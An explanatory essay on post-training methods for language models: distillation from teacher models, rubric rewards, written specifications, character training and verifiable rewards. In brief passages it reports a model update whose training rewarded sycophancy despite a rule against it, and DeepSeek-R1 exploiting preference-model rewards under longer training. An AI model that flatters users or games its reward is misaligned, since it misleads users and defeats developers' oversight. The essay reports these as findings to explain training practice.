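Distillation, which trains one model to match the output of another, makes the preference stage harder to isolate. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and programming. It then merges them by having the final model write answers and measuring how far its token probabilities are from those of each specialist $E_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}).$$

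The weight $w_i$ reflects the specialist's importance. In *DeepSeek-V4*, this step replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage of the company's previous model. GLM-5 uses a related method as its last step, to recover skills that later stages of training had eroded. Its teachers are the versions of the model saved at the end of those earlier stages, and each token $y_t$ that the final model writes has the advantage

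$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Suppose that the model, asked about the president in 2006, gives the wrong name "Al Gore" a probability of 0.50 at the point where the teacher gives it 0.02. Treated as one token, the name gets an advantage of $\log 0.04$, or −3.2, while words on which the two models agree get about zero. The signal thus picks out the error, which a preference pair cannot do.

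Training a final model in this way may involve no preference pairs or reward model scores. The model still acquires whatever preferences its teacher models learned, so people's judgements can influence it even if the last training stage contains none. Counting the human labels in that stage would underestimate this influence.

### What rubrics take over from raters

A rubric splits a judgement about the whole answer into smaller ones. In the method that *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) uses for comparison, a judge model receives the question, the answer and a numbered list of criteria. It decides whether the answer meets each criterion and gives a one-sentence reason. A program then combines the verdicts into a single reward.

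For the prompt about 2006, a rubric might give 5 points for naming George W. Bush, 5 for making no false claims, and 1 each for stating his dates in office and for keeping to two sentences. Answer A earns all 12 points. Answer B, with its error about the 2004 election, earns 6. Developers write the reasons for preferring A into the rubric in advance, so they can find and change a criterion that causes problems.

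Rubric-based rewards still require someone to write the criteria, and in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) human experts did. The paper reports results for GLM 4.6, a predecessor of GLM-5, after one training pass through a set of simulated customer-support tasks with these rewards. The model's score rose by 11.4 percentage points on new tasks of the same kind and by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside tests of using software tools. On one of the outside tests, the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts rose from 9.3% to 17.6%. These gains are relative to the model before this training, so they don't show whether the same experts would have achieved more by comparing answers.

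Models can write rubrics too. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), GPT-5 writes a separate rubric for each prompt, and smaller Qwen models apply it and also score the answer as a whole. People don't write the criteria or judge the individual answers, and influence both only through whatever GPT-5 learned about good answers from its own training.

Whoever writes a rubric makes the subjective choices in advance. In the example, the two 5-point criteria treat a false detail as being as serious as failing to name the president, and no automatic check can determine whether that is right. The judge model can also miss a false detail, as raters do.

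### Written specifications and character

The Model Spec and Claude's constitution set standards for a model's general conduct, as rubrics do for single answers. They settle questions that a developer once had to cover in instructions to raters, such as when to refuse a request or how to treat a political dispute. A written rule has no effect by itself. OpenAI notes that the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April update, but its training rewarded something else and its tests did not check for sycophancy.

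Character training, which Anthropic described in *Claude's Character* (2024), applies the same idea to personality. Researchers choose a trait, such as curiosity, and write it down. The model then writes messages to which the trait is relevant, answers each in several ways and ranks its answers by how well they show the trait. Anthropic trains a preference model on the rankings. This is still preference training, with pairs and a learned score, although no human rates the answers. Researchers still check closely how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

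People who compare answers therefore have less to do than in 2022, when about 40 contractors shaped most of InstructGPT's behaviour. They still supply labels for training judge models, provide examples of good style, and decide in trials whether a new version is pleasant to use. Experienced staff at OpenAI also talk to each model before its release, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". In the GPT-4o review, only these checks found a sign of trouble.

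### The shift towards verifiable rewards

Some developers now use no preferences in reinforcement learning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why JetBrains, which makes programming tools, made this choice for its model. A program can check the answer to every prompt in the model's reinforcement learning data, so a learned reward model would only have added noise. The choice suits this kind of model, but it was possible only because the developers picked prompts with checkable answers. A company whose customers ask for speeches and advice cannot do the same, because a program cannot check those answers.

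Figures for computing power show how reinforcement learning has grown, though hardly any separate out the part that uses preferences. DeepSeek reports that making DeepSeek-R1 from its base model took about 147,000 GPU hours (one graphics processor running for an hour), compared with 2.79 million for the base model itself. The later work was about 5% of the total, which includes all of R1's reinforcement learning and the preparation of some of its data. Most of the rewards came from automatic checks. For the later DeepSeek-V3.2, the company reports that post-training used more than 10% as much computing power as pre-training, with all methods counted together.

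DeepSeek-R1 also offers a rare indication of how much of a model's training uses preferences. The last stage of its reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used rewards from preference models only in the final 400. The company kept this part short because it had found that longer training on those rewards led the model to exploit them.
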